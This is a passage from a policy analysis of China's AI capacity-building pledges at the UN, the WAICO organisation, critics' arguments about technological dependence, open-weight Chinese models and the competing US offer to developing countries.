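Chinese officials have consistently presented the plan as a way of carrying out the resolution. Fu wrote to the Secretary-General on 15 October 2024 that China had drawn up the plan for that purpose, and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. In *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu At the Opening Ceremony*, Ma (2025) called the plan's visions and actions "important measures" to follow up on the resolution. According to China Daily, Amandeep Singh Gill, a senior UN official, also called the plan a timely response to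 the resolution.

This is a fair description of the workshops, since the resolution explicitly encourages countries to hold them. It is less accurate for the plan as a whole. China added cooperation on AI supply chains, which the resolution doesn't mention, and made "sovereign equality" a guiding principle. The plan does not refer to human rights in general, intellectual property or mutually agreed terms. China's government wrote the plan alone, so it didn't need the compromises that had won other countries' support for the resolution.

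### Did China hold the ten workshops?

The Chinese government and the UN Secretariat co-hosted the first workshop in Shanghai in early September 2024, before Wang announced the plan. Wang reported that nearly 40 countries took part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke there, according to Global Issues' *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024).

The second ran for six days in Beijing in May 2025. Ma counted participants from "nearly 40 countries and regional organizations", while China Daily reported 37 representatives from 35 developing countries. Participants met Chinese experts and visited leading AI companies.

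The third workshop opened in Shanghai on 20 October 2025, with officials from over 20 countries. *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025), an account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called it a "concrete step" in implementing both the resolution and the plan.

The official series had reached three workshops by the deadline, or two if the count starts with the plan. Starting with the plan fits the text better, because the plan describes the ten events as "building on" the first workshop. The most recent official count is also three. Fu (2026) told a meeting in May 2026 that the workshops had brought together nearly 200 representatives (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

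China hasn't necessarily missed its target, though. It promised "workshops and seminars", and the foreign ministry isn't the only body that runs them. *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) describes a Shanghai workshop affiliated with UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. Its participants visited a research institute on 23 October 2025, three days after the third workshop opened, and it is unclear whether the two workshops were separate events. In April 2026, after the deadline, China's science ministry hosted a two-week course for 21 people from 12 developing countries, according to CGAIG (2026), a Fudan University centre that supported it. If ministries held similar courses in 2025, China could have reached ten, but there appears to be no public list of them.

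Mi (2025) writes in *BRI meets AI*, an opinion piece in *China Daily*, that the first two workshops drew participants from "nearly 80 countries and international organizations". That looks like the sum of two groups of about 40, which would double-count any country that attended both.

None of these accounts gives the cost of the workshops or includes an independent assessment. The evidence that the workshops worked is mostly praise from people who attended. Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, commended China's "humility and generosity", and a Kenyan official hoped to take useful ideas home. These reactions are some evidence, but Zambia is China's partner in the project, and guests rarely criticise their hosts at an opening ceremony. A better test would be to ask participants a year later whether they had written an AI strategy, changed how their government buys software, or trained anyone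 else.

### From the resolution to a new organisation

In his September 2024 speech, Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A "group of friends" at the UN is an informal set of countries that promote a shared cause. China and Zambia launched this one in December 2024, after the resolution, so the group did not produce it. In May 2026, Fu referred to the "past two years since its establishment", which would wrongly put the group's founding before the resolution. Fu also credited the group with all three workshops, although the first took place three months before the group existed.

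China's next plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, was broader. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it on 26 July 2025. Its 13 points range from energy use to technical standards, and only one is devoted to capacity-building. That point encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure, run training programmes and arrange events where AI suppliers can meet buyers, but it gives no numbers or dates. The plan mostly describes what "we" need to do, whereas the 2024 plan listed what China would do.

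Two months later, at an event alongside the General Assembly's annual debate, China proposed the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. Mi describes it as a call for all countries to integrate AI deeply into their economies and societies. The initiative continued China's shift in emphasis from explaining the divide to spreading the use of AI.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a bigger step because governments have to sign an agreement to join. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Venezuela.

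Later reports give higher numbers because more countries have signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica joined on 30 and 31 July, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. That brought the total to 37. On 9 November, Xinhua reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had put the number of founding members at 38.

Signing the agreement is only the first stage. The spokesperson said that China had been the first to ratify it and that the organisation was still in preparation. The organisation has 38 member countries, far fewer than the resolution's 143 sponsors. The two figures are not fully comparable, since joining an organisation brings continuing obligations, while sponsoring a non-binding text takes only a signature. Still, support for China's resolution was a poor guide to how many governments would quickly join a body based in Shanghai.

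WAICO also fits poorly with Fu's 2024 argument that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. It is an independent organisation outside the UN system, but its founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing.

Xi drew the line from the resolution to WAICO in a speech the day after the signing, listing the 2023 Initiative, the resolution, the 2024 plan, the AI+ initiative and the new organisation as China's contributions. Xi then made three promises that are easier to check than most of the 2024 plan:

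- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years
- AI application centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

The training pledge works out at 1,000 places a year, several times the pace of the three official workshops. If 100 countries shared the places equally, each would get ten a year. Ten places could significantly strengthen a small ministry's AI team, but they would not give a country enough engineers to build an industry. Xi didn't say how long the courses would last, and a week of lectures would count as one place, the same as a year of technical training.

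The UN is meanwhile building its own programme. In July 2026 Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building (UN News, 2026). He also promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which could supply the money that Resolution 78/311 only encouraged governments to find.

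## What critics and developing countries answer

Few of China's critics deny that the divide exists. They argue that China's talk of the divide serves its own power, and that its remedy would leave poor countries dependent on China instead of the United States. Many developing countries have adopted Chinese technology without accepting the politics that critics fear will come with it.

### Whose interests the argument serves

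In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing once spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment and now also wants to rewrite the norms. Basu describes China's speeches at the UN and its sales abroad as "two sides of the same coin". In Basu's view, the sales add to China's material power, and the diplomacy makes a model of AI governance that puts state control ahead of individual liberty look legitimate.

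Other critics say that China separates help with AI from rules for governing it. *Assessing US-China tech competition in the Global South* (Dohmen, 2024) summarised a private workshop that the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, held in July 2024. Unnamed experts at the workshop said that China treats Western-style governance as an obstacle to development because it raises costs, keeps newcomers out and distracts from capacity-building. Their opinion is only partly right, because China's 2024 Action Plan covers the safety and regulation of AI, though not human rights in general.

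The critics seem right about what China prefers when it drafts a text alone, but the human-rights clauses in Resolution 78/311 show that the UN can get China to agree to a broader one.

Thibaut (2026) is more suspicious. In *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, a report for the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), Thibaut argues that China deliberately borrows the vocabulary of rights in its governance plans to shift its meaning towards state authority. That may be true, but it makes the objection very hard to test, because critics can then count any text against China, as indifferent if it leaves rights out and as cunning if it includes them.

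How governments use Chinese technology is better evidence. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* cites a 2019 investigation that found Huawei engineers had helped Zambian officials monitor political opponents. It also notes that Chinese technology exports seem to have had limited political effect in democracies but may help autocrats suppress dissent. Thibaut quotes the scholar Bulelani Jili, who writes that surveillance tools reach Africa "without public consent or robust accountability measures". The governments that buy these tools are partly responsible for that failure.

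China replies by appealing to sovereignty. Its 2023 Initiative calls on suppliers to obey local law and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. In July 2026 Xi added that AI should not erode "the cultural uniqueness of other nations". On this view, China supplies the tools and each government decides how to use them. Even if Beijing is sincere, this arrangement suits authoritarian governments best, because it gives citizens no claim against their own state.

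Basu concedes that China is behaving like other leading powers, and that the United States also shaped internet governance to suit its values and its companies. China's motives have little bearing on whether the gap exists, but they help predict which parts of the remedy it will deliver. Beijing has good reasons to train officials and give models away, but much less reason to help a country replace Huawei.

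Some evidence links Chinese money with political support for China. Thibaut cites a study by Raess, Ren and Wagner, who found that countries receiving more of China's commercially oriented state finance vote more like China in the General Assembly, especially if they are democracies. But Thibaut also cites research on Latin America that found governments were more inclined to borrow from China if they already voted differently from the United States. The influence could run in either direction, and neither study is about AI. A better test would compare governments' positions on AI and human rights before and after they accept Chinese projects or send officials to Chinese workshops. Knowing what the workshops teach would also help.

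### Swapping one dependence for another

Thibaut explains how reliance can grow through the Digital Silk Road, China's loose programme of digital projects abroad. A company that has built a country's phone network is well placed to sell it a data centre. A ministry that moves its records into that data centre then finds it easiest to buy AI tools that already run there. Each purchase makes sense on its own but makes switching suppliers more expensive, because the ministry would have to move its data, retrain its staff and replace software that works only with the old system.

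Low prices start the process. Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly cost 20–40% less than American ones, and by 2021 Huawei had built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Technical standards can then keep competitors out. If a government requires new equipment to meet Chinese specifications, a rival supplier has to redesign its product or give up the sale. By the end of 2023 China had 108 standards agreements with 65 national, regional and international bodies. The University of Virginia's *Digital Infrastructure as a PRC Strategic Resource* (2026) describes a similar progression from hardware to software and AI platforms, after which host governments adapt their regulations.

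It is hard to say how far this has gone. Thibaut puts the Chinese share of the cloud market at or near 100% in Mexico, Peru, Thailand and Malaysia, but the figures appear to count clusters of data centres rather than sales, and a customer in Lima can rent computing power from a data centre abroad. According to the Atlantic Council, Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud spending, and China's three largest providers receive less than a tenth. Neither set of figures shows which providers customers in Peru or Thailand pay.

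Tanzania's national broadband backbone, which China financed, expanded internet connectivity as intended. According to Thibaut, however, procurement followed Chinese regulations, and local firms mostly got low-value work. There was also too little training to fill the gaps in Tanzania's ability to operate and manage the network. The country still needed outside help to run it, and any AI service that uses the backbone depends on that help too.

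The case is limited as evidence about AI because Thibaut relies on a 2021 study that predates the boom in generative AI. Thibaut also does not compare the project with one from a European or American supplier, and some of these problems may be common to large foreign-built networks. Tanzania was still willing to work with China after this experience and signed up to WAICO in July 2026.

Saudi Arabia got better terms, presumably partly because of its money. The Saudi telecoms company STC owns 55% of a cloud venture with Alibaba and runs its daily operations, though the venture still depends on core technology licensed from Alibaba.

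Defenders of the Chinese offer reply that everyone outside the two leading countries has to depend on somebody. An article in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, argues that governments buying from China "are not naive about Chinese strategic interests" and that they compare two kinds of dependence and choose the one that costs less and has fewer conditions.

Chinese state media tend to point to results. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that shrimp farmers in Cambodia more than tripled their annual income per hectare after a China-ASEAN programme introduced feeding drones and water monitoring, but it gives no comparison with other farmers over the same period. Two of its other examples fit the critics' case. In Brazil, a Chinese state company uses its own AI model at its subsidiary, and in South Africa, the railway authority uses a monitoring system from Huawei. Both may make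 workers safer, but there is no sign that either gives local engineers a model they can take apart and rebuild.

Reading the contracts would settle much of this dispute by showing whether a government can take its data elsewhere, what that would cost, and who holds the administrator passwords. Researchers could also return to a project after five years to see who is running it.

### Why a downloaded model is different

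Open-weight models weaken the objection about dependence. If a user downloads one and runs it on their own servers, the developer cannot switch it off, raise its price or see what people type into it. The user can also retrain it on local languages or replace it with a competitor's model.

CRI Online (2026), a Chinese state outlet, summarised a *New York Times* report in which African developers compared using a Chinese model to owning a house and using a closed American one to renting. One example was Sunflower, a language model that a Ugandan coffee grower uses to exchange information about crops and farm management. Its developers avoided the enormous cost of training a model from scratch by building it on Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, though they still have to pay for servers.

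Some analysts think open models still create dependence. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that the models' popularity gives Beijing a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", from chips to applications. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, also warns of "strategic dependencies" and cites a Chinese observer who hopes that China will become the "mother ship" for systems that others build on its models.

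Neither explains in much detail how a free, downloadable model would do this. Most likely, developers would get used to one family of models, build their products around it and wait for the next release. They may also find that the models cost least to run on Chinese clouds or chips.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that developers' habit of using one country's models is weak. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports on a study of models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Developers had built 49.3% of the 2026 models on Chinese ones, up from 1.2% in 2023, while the American share fell from 79.5% to 35.9%. If developers could abandon American models that quickly, they could probably abandon Chinese ones too. South Korea has far more engineers than most developing countries,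 though, so a small team in Kampala might find switching harder.

### How many people use them, and for what

The data for developing countries are poor. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* describes a surge across Africa in the use of DeepSeek, whose free chatbot and open licence removed cost barriers. According to Republic World (2026), Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 11–14% in several African countries, including Uganda and Niger. The share was much higher in Cuba (49%) and Belarus (56%), where American products are restricted or limited. DeepSeek seems to do best where American products are hard to get, which supports the Chinese claim that exclusion matters. But the main cause of exclusion in these countries is probably sanctions and local restrictions, not limits on chips.

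Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in how people see the market, as ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) points out. In *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, says there is no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek is pulling ahead in Africa. Estimates of one company's market share also miss most of the relevant use, because nobody automatically learns how often people use copies of a model that run on private servers.

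More recent figures are larger but less specific. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reports usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. In one week of August 2026, its users ran 34.25 trillion tokens through Chinese models and 9.17 trillion through American ones. Those users are developers around the world who compare models, often on price, so the figures cannot show what people use in Africa or Latin America.

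Political censorship is a drawback of some Chinese models. In early 2025 the Atlantic Council asked DeepSeek-V3 what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 and what criticism China had faced over the Uyghurs. The model refused to answer either question, even for users outside China, while OpenAI's o1 answered both. China's internet regulator evaluates models before companies can release them, which helps explain the refusals.

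The test used only two questions and a model that DeepSeek has since replaced, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 behave. Censorship also matters more for some jobs than others. A farmer asking about coffee disease will hardly notice it, but a history teacher or a newsroom might. Owners of a downloaded copy can try to train the refusals out of it. Critics would worry more about a model that answers smoothly but leaves things out, because users might never notice. A good test would therefore cover many topics, several languages, and both original and retrained copies.

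China could also stop giving its best models away. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina, cites media reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to open models. She says it is unclear whether the reason is safety or fear of losing know-how. Schaefer adds that training costs are pushing companies towards closed models they can charge for, although Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source in July. If China imposed new limits, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Sunflower would keep working, but its developers would have to find another base model once Qwen3 became outdated.

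### Taking the technology without the rules

Southeast Asia is a good place to test whether Chinese equipment brings Chinese norms with it. In *Neither convergence nor resistance*, Carrozza (2026) examined where Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, all partners in the Digital Silk Road, got their rules on cybersecurity and AI ethics. The study draws on interviews with experts and officials, as well as government documents and speeches.

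All three countries had largely imported their cybersecurity rules from the West. Indonesia follows ISO 27001, an international standard for protecting information, and the Philippines modelled its privacy law on the European Union's. One interviewee in the Philippines called international cybersecurity "really a Western show". Chinese firms supply infrastructure in the region, but Carrozza found almost no Chinese influence on the rules, and interviewees distrusted Chinese platforms.

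The three governments had more choice in AI ethics, where they combined international principles with their own. Indonesian officials base digital ethics on Pancasila, the country's founding state philosophy. A Malaysian analyst said "we look at what other countries do, and we try to match it" to the domestic market. A Filipino data scientist described retraining foreign models because their data might not fit the Philippines.

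This is good evidence against the idea that countries automatically adopt Chinese norms along with Chinese equipment, but it depends on which countries were studied. Carrozza left out Cambodia and Laos, where Chinese influence on the rules would be most likely, because their heavy dependence on outside powers limits their freedom to set policy. Carrozza also expects the balance to shift if Western governments stop taking part in rule-making, since countries would then have fewer models to choose from. Countries could also adopt some Chinese ideas by following ISO standards, since, according to Thibaut, the Chinese company SenseTime holds several expert seats in ISO work.

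African governments have bargaining power of their own. Another article in The Diplomat says they play competing suppliers off against each other and often choose rules closer to the West's. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. That claim is now too broad, because WAICO has since gained 38 founding members. But joining WAICO is not the same as adopting its norms, and it has hardly begun to produce any.

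Some leaders welcome China's offer. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He argued that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy, and said Mongolia was ready to work with others, "including China". His position is close to the one the Atlantic Council's workshop attributed to Beijing, but he may hold it for reasons particular to Mongolia. Assel Zhanassova, a senior official in Kazakhstan's presidential administration, told Xinhua that her country wanted to "introduce the best Chinese AI models and technologies". Neither speaker was likely to criticise China in that setting.

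Others do not want to depend on any other country. When Brazil announced a $4 billion public investment in supercomputing in July 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked why so large a country should have to use American or Asian systems. "Why can't we have our own?" he said, according to the Atlantic Council. Brazil later signed the WAICO agreement, which is compatible with wanting independence if Brazil sees cooperation with China as one way to build its own industry.

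Global Voices' *The AI divide* reports a more general suspicion in Africa, where people at a 2025 conference on the state of AI kept asking who would benefit. The article criticises the Biden administration's chip tiers for favouring the Global North. It also criticises a company with a Chinese founder for acquiring nearly 7 million of Africa's internet addresses and leasing them to firms in Asia. Simons, in Ghana, sees the choice as more practical. He says Africans who cannot afford expensive systems use Meta's open Llama models or Chinese ones, alongside small African projects such as Masakhane and InkubaLM.

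Once WAICO publishes standards, researchers could more easily judge the claim that countries reject the package. They could check whether WAICO's members write the standards into law, and whether the most dependent members do so faster than the rest.

### What the United States offers instead

In 2024 the United States offered other countries technology as well as rules. It led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI and, according to Dohmen, still wanted the UN to play an important role. The State Department and eight companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, committed more than $100 million to computing, training and local data in other countries. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 also announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya.

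The Trump administration's offer is mainly commercial. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, listing chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Basu writes that the government has largely stopped competing over norms. It has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy and left two international groups, one promoting digital rights and the other helping countries build cybersecurity skills. Where the administration's AI plan discusses diplomacy, it aims to counter "Chinese influence in international governance bodies" but sets out no programme of its own for those bodies. Carrozza expects that this kind of withdrawal would strengthen China's position.

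American hardware has advantages. The Atlantic Council noted in 2025 that data centres with Chinese chips use more energy for the same work, a serious drawback where electricity is expensive. But a full American stack would create the same kind of dependence that critics see in a Chinese one, because a country that bought every layer from either power would have trouble switching suppliers. Cronin and Lai, in *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, warn that China is exporting an entire AI ecosystem, starting with chips and cloud services. Krishnan describes the American product in much the same way.

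Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks Washington underestimates the appeal of China's pitch. She writes in DigiChina that China offers developing countries protection from "the threat and arguable reality of exclusion" from the AI economy, and that this probably matters more in countries without leading AI labs. High prices can exclude people too. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, which is a lot of money in Uganda, and developers there still need something cheaper to use even if China is acting in its own interest.

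Costigan doubts that China will keep its promises when they conflict with its politics. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to reduce its reliance on Chinese models. Xi's call to protect cultural diversity seems to cover this, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.
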